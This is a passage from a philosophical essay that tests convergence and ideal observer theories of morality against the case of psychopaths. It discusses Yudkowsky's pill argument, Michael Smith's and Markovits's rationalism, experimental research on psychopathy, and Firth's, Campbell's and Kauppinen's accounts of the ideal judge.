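Yudkowsky's own version of the argument makes an exception for single mutations that disable an entire adaptation. D'Anna compared people with no empathy to albinos, whose genes for skin colour are present but broken. People without empathy may also be hard to spot. A commenter called razib noted that perhaps two per cent of people cannot recognise faces, and that few others had noticed because those affected find ways to hide it.

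The genetic argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that some people have a different and equally elaborate moral sense. It gives much less reason to doubt that some people's ordinary moral sense is weak, damaged or inactive, which is a more natural description of a psychopath. Caligula also has a positive love of suffering, but that might not require a special psychological mechanism. The ordinary pleasures of winning and taking revenge might be enough to produce it when there is no sympathy to restrain them.

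### The pill argument

Yudkowsky makes his best-known remarks about psychopaths at the end of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He says that even a psychopath shares your moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would decide to take a pill that made him stop being a psychopath. Yudkowsky adds that he would take such a pill himself if told that his ability to care about others was neurologically damaged.

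This is a conditional claim, and Yudkowsky immediately allows that some psychopaths might refuse the pill and that no argument might persuade them, even in principle. Critics who say he believes every human would end up with the same morality often overlook this. In the discussion below the post, he complained that readers were attributing views to him that he did not hold. He wrote that he did "not assert that all humans end up in the same moral frame", though he thought people usually underestimate how similar human minds are.

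Nobody in the discussion knew how many people would refuse. One commenter thought it far more extreme to claim that none of the 6.5 billion people then alive was a stable psychopath. Another replied that population size alone proves nothing, since none of those people is a unicorn either. That is true, but we have met people who somewhat resemble stable psychopaths, and we have never met anyone even slightly like a unicorn.

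Taking the pill might show that someone shares our standard, because if a cruel man chooses to become kind, something in him other than his cruelty must favour the change. He would be like Fred, who hated Steve but hoped to become a man who hated nobody.

But it matters why he takes the pill. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky wonders whether we could persuade a psychopath that a pill to make him "more human" would also make him happier. He might take it for that reason alone, or because he was tired of going to prison. Taking it would be very good for the people around him, and it would be evidence of what his reflective self would choose. It would not show that he had cared about other people all along unless he took it at least partly for their sake.

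### Who would want the pill?

Roko thought that a person who lacked concern for others could not want the pill for their sake. He told Yudkowsky flatly that Yudkowsky would not take it himself if he lacked that concern, and that he could say otherwise only because he was imagining the choice with his present feelings intact. Roko also thought it inconsistent of Yudkowsky to hold that no information would persuade a paperclip-making machine that it needed a pill to make it love human babies, but that information could persuade a human who loved nobody to take one.

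Yudkowsky answered, "I said 'damaged' not 'missing'." He was imagining that he was still his present self and learned that his ability to care was damaged compared with other people's. He would want to repair it, even though doing so would change his values, because he values humanity and wants to stay with it. He did not want to be "off in some lonely unoccupied volume of mindspace", meaning with a mind unlike anyone else's.

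The distinction answers Roko when the damage is only partial. Someone with a little concern for others can wish he had more, just as a man with a poor memory can wish he remembered his friends' birthdays. If people mostly differ in how strongly the same mechanisms respond, as Tooby and Cosmides suggest, many callous people may be in this position, though whether they want to change is an empirical question. But Roko is right about someone who has no concern for others at all. Yudkowsky's wish to stay with humanity is itself a kind of attachment. Victor may find it convenient to be unlike other people, and there is no reason to assume he shares that attachment.

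A commenter called Zubon then asked whether the argument also worked in the other direction. If Yudkowsky learned that he cared about others much more than most people do, would he take a pill to care less, so that his mind was more like everyone else's? Zubon added that anyone who doesn't think he should be a bit more sociopathic should ask how likely it is that he already has exactly the right amount of empathy. Roko, who had been about to make the same point, admitted that his own empathy felt exactly right to him, but thought this was probably a bias towards the status quo. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky's ability to believe in a personal creator was damaged compared with most people's, and asked whether he would like a pill for that.

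These questions are awkward for him, because a wish to be like other people would be a reason to take all of the pills. A defender could reply that this wish was only one of his reasons. He also cares about people, so he can consistently take the pill that repairs his concern for them and refuse the pill that would reduce it. But this reply relies mostly on his concern for others. Zubon's question therefore strengthens Roko's objection, because a psychopath lacks that concern and his decision would depend on how much he happened to mind being different.

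Other commenters reversed the example. One asked whether an ordinary person who would choose to become a psychopath shares a moral frame with psychopaths. Another guessed that plenty of people would take a pill that made them psychopaths if it had few social consequences. Jadagul, who said his highest goal was to make himself happy, found the question difficult. He decided that he took such pleasure in other people that the person left after the pill would not be him, and he was not sure he cared whether that person was happy. A psychopath could refuse a pill that would make him kind on the same grounds, because he might regard the kinder man as a stranger even if he believed that man would be happier.

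Virge, another commenter, objected to the word "damaged". Yudkowsky wrote as though psychopaths and everyone else formed two distinct groups, one of them defective, when human traits vary continuously. Virge asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that, if he were fully informed, he would take a pill to change his orientation. People have often mistaken a minority's sexuality for a fault that needed fixing. In Virge's view, appealing to an idealised morality that everyone would accept "if they knew enough and weren't defective" is circular, because the theorist can classify any dissenter as defective.

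Yudkowsky replied that he did not claim to be sure. He thought that people exaggerate how alien their opponents are and confuse disputes about means with disputes about ends. He also said that we would enforce only some of our values against others. We would not enforce a taste for pepperoni pizza, for example, and he himself would not enforce any view about whether people should be heterosexual. If humans did fall into groups that differed in the values they would enforce, he would expect groups such as male adults, female children, or people with a particular sort of neurological damage, rather than Muslims and Christians.

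This answers the comparison to sexual orientation, which harms nobody, but it does not justify the word "defective". D'Anna tried to defend the word on the grounds that some traits are failures in terms of natural selection, whatever we think of them morally. Virge answered that evolutionary success is irrelevant to the question of how actual people's moral judgments differ, and that seems correct. If we learned that generosity had begun as a harmful mutation, we would not think any less of it. A fault in a psychopath's brain would help explain why he differs from us, but it would not show that his reflective wishes are really the same as ours.

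In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky restricts his hope of agreement to "neurologically intact" humans. If "intact" means having the usual concern for other people, then all intact people have it by definition. If it means having a brain that works as it evolved to work, the claim is substantive, but psychopaths might then be intact. Virge suggested settling for a best-fit human morality, a compromise that minimises total disagreement among well-informed people. After reading Yudkowsky's clarifications, Virge accepted that their positions had been closer than they seemed.

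### If the unity is only approximate

The claim about language holds whatever we find out about human nature. Even if a tenth of humanity would refuse the pill, Anna would still be saying something true when she called torture wrong, because her standard doesn't depend on other people's. But she would talk past more people, because more of them would be like Victor.

People can have a real disagreement without having identical standards. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob says that two moralities may be similar "up to the third decimal place", or just similar enough to give the same answer on the issue at hand. This condition is reasonable, and ordinary people probably meet it when the issue is torturing strangers, but they may not on harder questions. Small differences between two people's present values might shrink or grow as both learned more. Yudkowsky himself says that if two people had a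 million years to think, their conclusions could be a lot closer than their current argument suggests, or might not be.

Approximate unity helps least with psychopaths, the people the objection is about. It would give Anna good reason to presume that a stranger on a bus shares her standard. But she knows that Victor is a psychopath, and she can infer little about him from what she knows about most people, because psychologists have singled him out for lacking what most people have. Similarly, she could not infer that a dialysis patient has working kidneys from the fact that nearly everyone does.

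Approximate psychological unity is enough for a speaker-indexed theory like Yudkowsky's, but not for a convergence theory, which requires everyone to agree.

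## The answer that a fully rational person would not be cruel

Moral rationalists hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so Caligula would give up his cruelty if he reasoned well enough. They think this can give a convergence theory an explanation of why people would agree that does not depend on what human beings happen to have in common.

### How reflection could change basic desires

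In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith builds on three conditions for full rationality that the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Caligula seems to meet all three. But Smith thought correct deliberation could change a person's desires more than Williams had allowed, including by creating new basic desires and destroying old ones.

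Suppose a woman wants her brother, her neighbour and a colleague to recover from illness. On reflection, she may decide that these wishes make more sense as cases of a general desire for people to be well. If she acquires that desire, she will start to care about strangers too. She may also notice that she wants a former classmate to suffer, find that nothing else she values supports this desire, and lose it. In this process, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. Smith holds that coherence also requires our desires to match our beliefs about what is desirable, so an argument that changes those beliefs should change what we want.

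This could remove a lot of ordinary cruelty, which often conflicts with a person's other values. It would not remove Caligula's, because a desire for everyone else to suffer is as general as a desire for everyone to flourish, and nothing else he wants conflicts with it. Smith accepts that people can want very different things even when their desires are fully general, coherent and unified.

That is why he also required all fully rational agents to agree, including every possible one and not just actual people. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident. Agreement among all possible rational agents would answer the objection from luck, but requiring it makes the theory very vulnerable to the counterexample of Caligula.

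### Why Smith abandoned his first argument

In 1994 Smith expected people's moral views to converge as religious thinking declined and critical thinking improved. He now thinks his argument for this was circular, and he illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent reasoners, and each has carefully considered the other's premises and found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could agree to.

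If fully rational people must agree, at least one of the two has made a mistake. We cannot find out which by asking whose premises lead to the truth about what is desirable, because Smith's theory defines that truth as whatever ideal reasoners would agree to want. We would first have to know who the ideal reasoners are. In the book he tried to disqualify people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now says he never showed how to identify either fault without first assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

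Caligula could be a third reasoner alongside the two philosophers. Most people would say his premises were far worse than theirs, but the 1994 theory gives us no independent way to show that they were.

### Smith's new argument from agency

Smith's replacement starts from what it is to be an agent, a being that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. He borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A parasite, for example, is a better parasite the more successfully it feeds off its host. Smith thinks agents have such a standard too, and that an ideal agent reliably does what he has reason to do and would still do it if his circumstances were somewhat different.

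Smith uses this standard to compare theories of reasons. On a Humean theory, a person's reasons depend on the desires he would have if his desires were coherent. Even a Humean agent with perfect self-control and complete knowledge of how to get what he wants could easily fail to do what he has reason to do. He may want something now that will destroy his ability to get what he wants later. Other people may stop him, unless their desires happen to fit with his, he is strong enough to dominate them, or they cannot reach him.

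Smith solves this by making two desires part of being an ideal agent. One is a desire that everyone be able to learn how to satisfy their desires and be able to satisfy them. The other is a desire not to interfere when people use those abilities, as long as they are not interfering with others. Ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so each can rely on the rest. Smith thinks this theory makes acting on one's reasons more reliable than the Humean theory does, without adding anything mysterious to the world. All ideal agents would share these two desires but could otherwise want anything. Smith no longer thinks they would have to agree about everything.

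If this is right, Caligula fails as an agent, because torture interferes with his victim about as thoroughly as possible. He would have a reason to stop even if he could not get rid of his desire to torture, and self-control would help him act on that reason.

However, other people's restraint, not his own, protects Caligula from interference. He could agree that he would be safer among people who never interfered with anyone, and still interfere with them. Smith can reply that a theory of reasons has to treat everyone alike, so if other people can be criticised for lacking the desire not to interfere, Caligula can be too. But this assumes that we should prefer theories of reasons on which ideal agents act more reliably. It is not obvious why we should, since some of our reasons might be hard to act on. Smith postpones the argument that his account of the ideal agent is the best one. He also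 admits that his argument leaves the weights of the reasons to help and not to interfere "extremely vague".

Caligula might also accept that he is a defective agent and not care. A tick that cannot hold on to a dog is a poor parasite, but nothing follows about what the tick ought to do. Smith could answer that Caligula, unlike a tick, can ask what he has reason to do, and so cannot treat the standards of agency as irrelevant to him. This answer seems reasonable if those standards include concern for other people, but Caligula disputes that they do.

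### The Kantian argument from valuing oneself

Kantians try to derive that concern from something Caligula already accepts. Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats his own ends as worth pursuing must value his own humanity, meaning his capacity to set ends for himself, and cannot then consistently deny the value of humanity in other people. Julia Markovits gives a particularly clear argument of this type in *Moral Reason* (2014). *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* (Sobel 2016) divides her argument into four steps, roughly as follows.

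1. Whatever a person values after deliberating rationally gives that person reasons.
2. A rational person must be able to explain why his valuing something has this effect.
3. He cannot explain it by saying that each person's values give reasons only to that person.
4. The only coherent explanation is that he is valuable himself, and that what valuable beings rationally value is worth pursuing. Other people are valuable in the same way, so their ends give him reasons too.

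Suppose Caligula says that his wish to see a stranger in agony gives him a reason to torture her. When asked why his wishes should matter, he says they matter because he matters. Markovits would point out that the stranger matters for the same reason he does, and that she wishes to be left alone.

Sobel thinks that a coherent person can refuse the third step. Caligula can say that everyone's considered values give reasons to the person who has them. His own values then give him a reason to torture the stranger, and hers give her a reason to escape. He can accept both claims without contradicting himself, just as a chess player can see that his opponent has a reason to take his queen without having any reason himself to help. He also claims no special status for himself, since the principle applies to everyone.

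One of Markovits's arguments against this move relies on a claim she suspects is true, that we can recognise a parent's reason to benefit her own child only if we think it is good, from anyone's point of view, for people to benefit their children. Sobel replies that she gives no argument for this claim and that a rational person could reject it. He does not say the claim is false, but if rational people can reject it, it cannot show that every immoral person is incoherent.

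She also accuses her opponent of lacking humility. A man who cares only about stamp collecting, she argues, would be dismissing most other people's sense of what is valuable without being able to defend doing so. Sobel finds this convincing against a collector who thinks that his own values create reasons for everyone while other people's values create none, but it does not work against one who thinks that each person's values give that person reasons.

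Sobel also points out that "incoherent" can mean either contradictory or poorly organised. Markovits criticises an imaginary person who treats her reasons to eat pomegranates and to play the board game Parcheesi as having no common explanation. That may be a fault in her thinking, but it does not make her thinking contradictory. Caligula does not even have this fault, because he can explain all his reasons by the same general principle.

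In his new argument, Smith moves from concern for one's own future agency to concern for everyone's. Another of Sobel's points counts against this step. Sobel thinks the two are different because a person exists over time, so her reasons can sensibly depend on what she will value later as well as on what she values now. A stranger's values are never hers. Caligula could therefore accept that reason requires him to look after his own future and still deny that it requires him to spare anyone else.

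### Zarpentine's argument from real psychopaths

Sobel argues that a person could be rational and have no reason to be moral. Chris Zarpentine argues that real psychopaths refute Smith's 1994 theory. If some psychopaths are fully rational and still do not share our moral reasons, then rational agents do not all agree.

Zarpentine cites research that found that psychopaths have weak emotional responses to other people's distress. He thinks this deficiency explains why they treat moral rules much as other people treat rules of etiquette. Since the deficiency is not a fault in their reasoning, he concludes that some of them may be fully rational.

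These people need not enjoy others' pain as Caligula did. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes actual psychopaths as "not especially sadistic". But indifference is still a problem for a convergence theory, because if a fully rational person does not care whether a stranger suffers, then not every fully rational person wants the stranger spared.

One of the two replies Zarpentine considers is that Smith could say the psychopath has failed to make his desires systematically justifiable. But a psychopath's desires might fit together well, and Smith cannot require them to match the correct moral beliefs, because his theory was supposed to determine which beliefs are correct. Smith later made much the same criticism of the book himself.

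The other reply is that the psychopath is intellectually arrogant, because he keeps his opinion about what rational people would want even though almost everyone disagrees. Zarpentine answers that the psychopath may reasonably doubt that rational people would ever agree. Smith had cited growing agreement about slavery, democracy, and the rights of women and workers as evidence of moral progress through reason. Zarpentine prefers the philosopher Richard Rorty's explanation that people had become easier to move with "sad and sentimental stories". If Rorty is right, a psychopath who is unmoved by such stories has not necessarily missed an argument.

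The weak point in Zarpentine's case is the inference that psychopaths' reasoning is sound because their deficiency is emotional. A person can be deficient in both emotion and reasoning, and one deficiency may cause the other.

### The reply that psychopaths reason badly

Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett defend rationalism by questioning this step. In *Moral unreason* (2005), Maibom argues that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, and that rationalists can therefore explain psychopaths' immorality as well as people who base morality on emotion can. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (2006), Kennett also concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence.

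Some of that evidence comes from psychopaths' lives. Wonderly retells a story from the psychologist Robert Hare about a man who stopped to buy beer on his way to a party and had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk home, so he used a heavy piece of wood to rob the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. Kennett says that psychopaths often use means "grossly disproportionate" to what they want. A psychopath may also plan to become a professional athlete and then, later the same day, a doctor, without preparing for either career.

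Maibom relies on the principle that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means in their power. She thinks laboratory experiments show that psychopaths fail to do this. *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* (Jurjako and Malatesti, 2016) describes the main experiments.

In 1957 David Lykken tested passive-avoidance learning, or learning not to do things that bring punishment. Participants worked through a "mental maze" of 20 decisions, choosing one of four levers each time. One lever moved them on, and the other three were wrong, one of which gave an electric shock. Over repeated attempts, psychopaths were worse than other participants at learning to avoid the shocks.

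In a card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues used in 1987, each player started with ten chips and could stop at any time. A face card or an ace won a chip, and a number card lost one. The chance of losing rose by ten percentage points with every ten cards, until it was impossible to win. Psychopaths tended to keep playing longer than other players, even though they were losing.

Reversal learning involves noticing that a rule has changed. In one computer task, participants choose between two stimuli, such as two shapes, and see on the screen whether they chose correctly. Once they have learned which one is correct, the correct answer switches to the other. Psychopaths make more mistakes after the switch and adapt more slowly, although in some versions of the task they do as well as other people.

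Psychopaths also do badly on the Iowa gambling task, in which participants draw 100 cards from four decks. Ten cards from either bad deck win $1,000 in imitation money but lose $1,250. Ten from either good deck win only $500 but lose only $250. They choose the bad decks too often and end up with larger losses.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Newman's response modulation hypothesis is that psychopaths concentrating on a goal have trouble shifting attention to anything outside it, such as a sign that the rewards have changed. James Blair's rival theory is that their brains do not attach the usual emotional value to good and bad outcomes. K. S. Blair (2006) also describes theories on which psychopaths have trouble learning from punishment but choose between rewards as well as other people do, or even better.

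Jurjako and Malatesti argue that none of this shows irrationality. Williams imagined a man who orders gin and tonic and unknowingly receives a glass of petrol. If he drinks it, he is mistaken about what is in the glass, but he is not irrational. Similarly, a colour-blind person may do badly at a task that depends on seeing red, without reasoning badly about what he can see. Jurjako and Malatesti say that, on either Newman's or James Blair's theory, psychopaths lack information that the other participants have, and they cannot use means they have not noticed.

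Psychopaths do much better in some versions of the tasks. They perform normally when the only aim is to avoid punishment. In the card game, they do as well as other people if they have to pause before each choice and can see their total winnings. One could take this to show that the information was available to them all along. Jurjako and Malatesti reply that the easier versions use different mental processes, so they do not show what a psychopath could have noticed in the harder ones. This reply is plausible. The results also support their case more directly, because they suggest that psychopaths can use the information sensibly once they have it.

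Also, someone who fails to notice a change in a card game may still be able to plan a life. According to PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*, most studies have used simple two-option tasks, which do not capture the complexity of everyday decisions. Jurjako and Malatesti argue in *Neuropsychology and the Criminal Responsibility of Psychopaths* that the available data do not show the general incapacities that would excuse psychopaths from responsibility for their crimes.

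Kennett's examples may therefore be better evidence than the experiments. She argues that to be rational, a person must not only find means to his immediate ends but also ask whether his desires give him good reasons to act, and control himself accordingly. But many of the psychopaths researchers study are in prison, and those who plan well are presumably harder to catch. Wonderly notes that some psychopaths avoid prosecution, and that some become rich and powerful.

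### Would better reasoning make a psychopath care?

If Maibom and Kennett are right, Zarpentine has not found an actual fully rational psychopath. But Smith's 1994 theory depends on what people would want if they were fully rational, whatever they are like now. Becoming fully rational would correct both a psychopath's ignorance and his poor reasoning, so it matters less than one might expect which of the two explains the experiments. The rationalist still has to show that the corrected psychopath would care about other people.

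Paul Litton gives one reason to expect that a fully rational person would not be cruel in *Responsibility status of the psychopath* (2008). He argues that the ability to govern oneself rationally includes the ability to understand moral considerations and act on them. Anyone who truly cannot grasp moral reasons should therefore have wider problems with reasoning, and Litton thinks the research on psychopaths strongly suggests that they do.

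Psychopaths both plan poorly and lack concern for others, but this does not show that one causes the other. Wonderly asks why psychopaths' moral deficits seem so much more severe than their general problems with reasoning. Many people are impulsive and bad at planning but kind. The philosopher Shaun Nichols points out that very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can distinguish moral rules from conventions, which psychopaths did badly at in early studies. This makes it unlikely that poor planning explains psychopaths' lack of concern.

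A rationalist could instead look for a common cause. Maibom suggests that if psychopaths feel too little fear and sadness to learn from punishment, this may prevent them from learning morality. She counts the ability to learn from punishment as a rational ability. But a child who learned only from punishment might know which acts would get her into trouble and still hit her brother whenever nobody was watching.

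Gary Watson proposes that psychopaths cannot value things in the full sense, which includes having standards for criticising and correcting their own desires. Neil Levy suggests that they have difficulty with "mental time travel", which makes it harder for them to grasp what a person is and what it means to harm one. These explanations are more promising because they could account for both a psychopath's neglect of his own future and his treatment of other people. If Levy is right, a psychopath who learned to imagine his own future might better understand what his victims lose. But a person can understand a harm very well without caring about it, as Caligula does when he hurts his victims.

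If the man in Hare's story had normal attention, foresight and self-control, he would probably walk home for his wallet, since that would be better for him than going to prison. The attendant would be safer, but only because hurting him was a bad way to get beer. If the man could rob the petrol station on another night with no risk of being caught, better planning would make the robbery more likely to succeed. The card game suggests something similar. Psychopaths became better at keeping their chips when they had to pause and could see their winnings, although the game had no victim and so could not have tested concern for others.

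Kennett can reply that psychopaths may lack something deeper than foresight. Like Kant, she regards reverence for reason, the concern to act as reason requires, as the core moral motive. A psychopath who gained this concern would want to be able to justify his actions, which a merely prudent egoist might not. But the psychopath could still offer the justification Sobel describes, that his values give him his reasons and his victim's values give her hers. To reject it, he would need a better defence of Markovits's third step, or some other argument that the victim's values give him reasons too.

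## The answer that the ideal judge must be impartial and normal

An ideal observer theorist can reply that the psychopath was the wrong person to consult. When two neighbours quarrel over a fence, we look for a judge who knows the facts and has nothing to gain, rather than asking what either neighbour would want on reflection. On an ideal observer theory, an act is right if and only if such a judge would approve of it, whoever performs it. So what Caligula would want on reflection has no bearing on whether torture is right, unless he could be the judge.

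### Could Caligula be the judge?

Roderick Firth gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1952. He held that a moral statement about an act means that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

The ideal judge's knowledge must be of non-moral facts because the theory would otherwise be circular. Taliaferro (2005) points out in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that defining right acts as those approved by someone who already knows which acts are right would tell us very little. Caligula can have the required non-moral knowledge.

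Firth called the power of vivid imagination omnipercipience. Requiring it of the ideal judge might exclude some psychopaths, if nobody can fully imagine another person's terror without feeling some of it. But it would not exclude Caligula, who enjoys knowing exactly what his victims feel.

A disinterested observer has no desires that essentially concern particular people, such as himself or his family. Caligula fails this condition if he wants everyone except himself to suffer, because that desire refers to a particular person. He meets it if he favours all suffering, including his own, but this would make him stranger without making him any less cruel.

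A dispassionate judge has no emotions aimed at particular individuals, such as jealousy or personal hatred. Fred's hatred of Steve would disqualify him, but Caligula has no personal hatred of his victims. Caligula is also consistent, because he always approves of torture. He therefore meets every condition except, perhaps, being "otherwise normal".

Firth could have excluded Caligula by requiring the observer to be compassionate. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) quotes the passage where Firth considers and rejects this requirement. Firth saw no logical mistake in adding love and compassion, but he doubted that they made anyone a better judge, however much they improved him as a person. He thought their value to a judge lay in the knowledge and disinterestedness that usually go with them. Caligula is a problem for this view because he has the knowledge and disinterestedness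 without the compassion.

Richard Henson made a similar objection in 1956. He saw no reason to think that Firth's observer would approve of people being happy rather than unhappy. One might answer that most people do, but Campbell replies that if anyone who meets the conditions is an ideal observer, some sadists and psychopaths will be ideal observers. Because Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer, a single cruel one would be enough to prevent agreement. Like a convergence theorist, Firth could not then say that sparing the stranger is right.

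Richard Brandt argued in 1955 that observers who met Firth's conditions could still disagree. His criticism doesn't depend on psychopaths. For example, an observer from a society that prizes honour and one from a society that prizes mercy might disagree about whether a murder victim's son should forgive the killer, even if both know everything about the murder and neither has any connection with it. Brandt also saw many merits in the theory, and Kawall quotes his long list of them. Among them are that it explains why we value advice from knowledgeable and impartial people, and why our sympathies are properly involved in moral thinking.

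Later defenders of the theory have disagreed about how serious this is. Thomas Carson accepts that ideal observers may differ. Ben-Moshe explains in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that this leaves Carson with objectively correct answers to some moral questions but not others. Taliaferro and others see no reason to expect ideal observers to disagree. It would be tolerable if the theory had no answer about the murdered man's son, but much worse if it had none about torture. Whether it has an answer about torture depends on what "otherwise normal" means.

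### Normal as average

"Normal" could mean statistically typical. Most people dislike seeing a stranger in agony, so on this reading Caligula is not normal and cannot be the judge.

Suppose the whole human race is a town of 1,000 people. Ten approve of torturing people for fun, and 990 are horrified by it. The typical inhabitant disapproves, so on this account torture is wrong. A fever then kills 985 of the 990. Ten of the fifteen survivors approve of torture, so the typical inhabitant is now cruel. An observer who is "otherwise normal" would therefore approve, and torture would have become right, although it hurts just as much as before. The ten could even have caused this deliberately by poisoning the well. Campbell imagines a similar accident that leaves only sadists and psychopaths alive, and concludes that a theory of moral value should not depend on changes in the population.

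A theorist can avoid this result by fixing the meaning of "normal" to whatever is typical of actual people now, much as Yudkowsky fixes "right" to the speaker's present values. The fever then makes no difference. But what is typical now could have been different. David Lewis, who accepted a theory of this kind, admitted that we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze", and that we would then have been right to call them values. He found this disturbing but did not give up the theory. This is the objection from luck again, which Campbell agrees is not decisive.

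The statistical reading has another problem, which fixing the date does not solve. Someone with extraordinary compassion is as far from the average as someone with extraordinarily little, so if being untypical disqualifies Caligula, it should also disqualify a saint. A theorist who wants to exclude only Caligula must be relying on some other standard. Campbell says that if we prefer ordinary people's reactions because ordinary people have something that psychopaths lack, we should work out what it is and put it in the definition.

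### Normal as healthy

A common condition can still be an illness, as tooth decay is. Rost et al. (2022) report that the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem worried that "normal" in medicine tends to be defined in merely statistical terms. If "normal" means healthy, the ten cruel people in the town may have been ill all along, and outliving their neighbours would not make them healthy. Kawall's dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), gives health a less direct role. In his account, ideal observers have the traits that psychologically healthy human beings would consider ideal.

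This improves on the statistical reading, but it is hard to say what makes a mind healthy. If a healthy mind is one that lets a person function and be content, Caligula's mind is healthy. If it is one that works as it evolved to work, the theorist has the same trouble Yudkowsky had with "neurologically intact". Psychopaths might count as healthy, and even if they didn't, a malfunction would not by itself discredit their moral judgment.

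One could say instead that a lack of concern for others is a disorder in itself, whatever its origin and however well the person functions. Doctors may have good reasons to classify it that way, because such people are dangerous and some might benefit from treatment. But a theorist who disqualifies a moral judge on this ground seems to rely on the view that people ought to care about one another.

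### Normal as decent

In everyday speech, "normal" often carries some approval. Four studies by the psychologist Bear and the philosopher Knobe suggest that people's idea of what is normal combines what is average with what is ideal. This may be why Firth's last condition, that the judge be "otherwise normal", looks so harmless. Someone who reads it will probably picture an ordinary, decent person, without noticing that the other conditions don't require decency.

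If "normal" means morally decent, Caligula can never be the judge, whatever happens to the population and whatever doctors decide about psychopathy. But then we need to know what decency is. If a decent person is one who approves of what is right, the theory's definition of rightness is circular.

### Too thin or too thick

The ideal observer theorist therefore faces a dilemma. If the ideal judge needs only knowledge, imagination, impartiality and consistency, Caligula can qualify. Requiring decency or kindness as well excludes him, but it relies on part of the morality that the theory was supposed to explain. Anyone who combines many people's wishes into one verdict faces a similar problem in deciding whom to leave out.

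Kawall openly builds virtue into the ideal, holding that an act is right if and only if an "unimpaired, omniscient virtuous observer" would judge it right. This is informative only if he can say what virtue is without using the idea of right action. If virtues were the traits that make a human life go well, for example, he would have to show that cruelty always makes a life go badly, even for someone like Caligula who enjoys it.

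Campbell prefers to drop "otherwise normal". His observer is properly informed and rational, and cares impartially about the welfare of every conscious creature for its own sake. Its psychology is otherwise as simple as these traits allow. Such an observer could not be sadistic or indifferent to suffering.

Jonathan Harrison complained in 1971 that ideal observer theorists were "rigging the election", because they would keep redefining the observer until he approved of whatever they already approved of. Campbell answers that the word "moral" does not appear in his description of the observer, so the definition is not literally circular. He also says he is proposing a better concept of moral value, not reporting what people already mean by it, and that anyone who does this has to start from some existing convictions. An observer who cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia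 would be useless to moral theory, because morality is about things like happiness, justice and how we treat each other.

That is a good reason to reject the grass-counter, but it doesn't work against Caligula. An observer who wanted as much suffering as possible would be concerned with the right subject but would want the wrong thing. To choose the benevolent observer over the malevolent one, Campbell needs the conviction that suffering is bad. He can use it, since he openly tries to preserve as many of our ordinary moral beliefs as he can, but then his theory does not explain why cruelty is wrong. It may be more useful on questions where kind people disagree, such as how to weigh a large benefit to one person against small benefits to many.

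Taliaferro reports that critics call even the appeal to impartiality circular, because impartiality is already a moral ideal. He suggests answering this charge with another common criticism, that impartiality is undesirable. If philosophers seriously dispute whether a good person must be impartial, impartiality can hardly be an obvious moral ideal that the theorist has slipped in. This is a fair defence of impartiality, but it would not work for kindness, because hardly any philosopher disputes that a good person avoids cruelty.

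### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's 2005 complaint about cleaning the watch applies even to the thin conditions. In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen sets out the justifications that Enoch considers and rejects.

One of them appeals to how people actually argue about values, since we discount the opinions of the ignorant and the biased. Enoch replies that we do so because we believe, perhaps wrongly, in an independent truth that such people are likely to miss.

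The challenge is particularly awkward for the requirement that the judge be "otherwise normal". If we want a normal judge because abnormal ones make moral mistakes, there must be moral facts for them to be mistaken about. If we want one because we dislike Caligula's verdicts, we are doing what Harrison complained of. Sobel replies to Enoch that information lets people respond to an option as it really is, but this doesn't help, because Caligula sees torture as it really is.

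Kauppinen answers that we idealise to solve practical problems. If people act on their first reactions, the results are bad by their own standards; his examples are ill health, garish wallpaper and broken marriages. Different problems call for different corrections. Someone whose choices keep disappointing him needs more information and some thought about his future desires. Moral judgment solves the problem of conflict between people with competing aims. As Hume noticed, if each of us judged people only by how they affect us and our friends, we would constantly contradict one another. We therefore learn to defer to a point of view that people with different interests can share. Kauppinen tentatively describes it as that of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator "with otherwise normal emotional tendencies".

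This is an answer to Enoch, because it gives a reason for idealising that doesn't refer to independent moral facts. It also gives Kauppinen a reason to exclude Caligula without assuming that cruelty is wrong, since people who took a sadist's approval as their guide would soon be fighting each other.

It is less clear that the answer works when the victims are powerless. Suppose that after the fever the ten cruel survivors want to torture the other five, who are too weak to resist. Letting them might cause little open fighting, and it would give most people what they want. Kauppinen requires a solution that avoids conflict reliably, not just by luck, so he could reply that the strong may one day be weak. He could also count the victims' frustrated wish to be left alone as a conflict in itself. But if the ten were sure to stay strong, they could ask why a point of view that favours the five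 is the best solution to *their* problem. Kauppinen specifies that the spectator is sympathetic, but the practical argument for sympathy seems weakest when the victims cannot protect themselves.

### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Ben-Moshe tries to derive the conditions from ordinary moral life. He thinks Firth made the observer so godlike that it is unclear how we could know the observer's reactions or why they should bind us. He draws on Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), according to which people form the idea of an ideal judge from their experience of judging and being judged.

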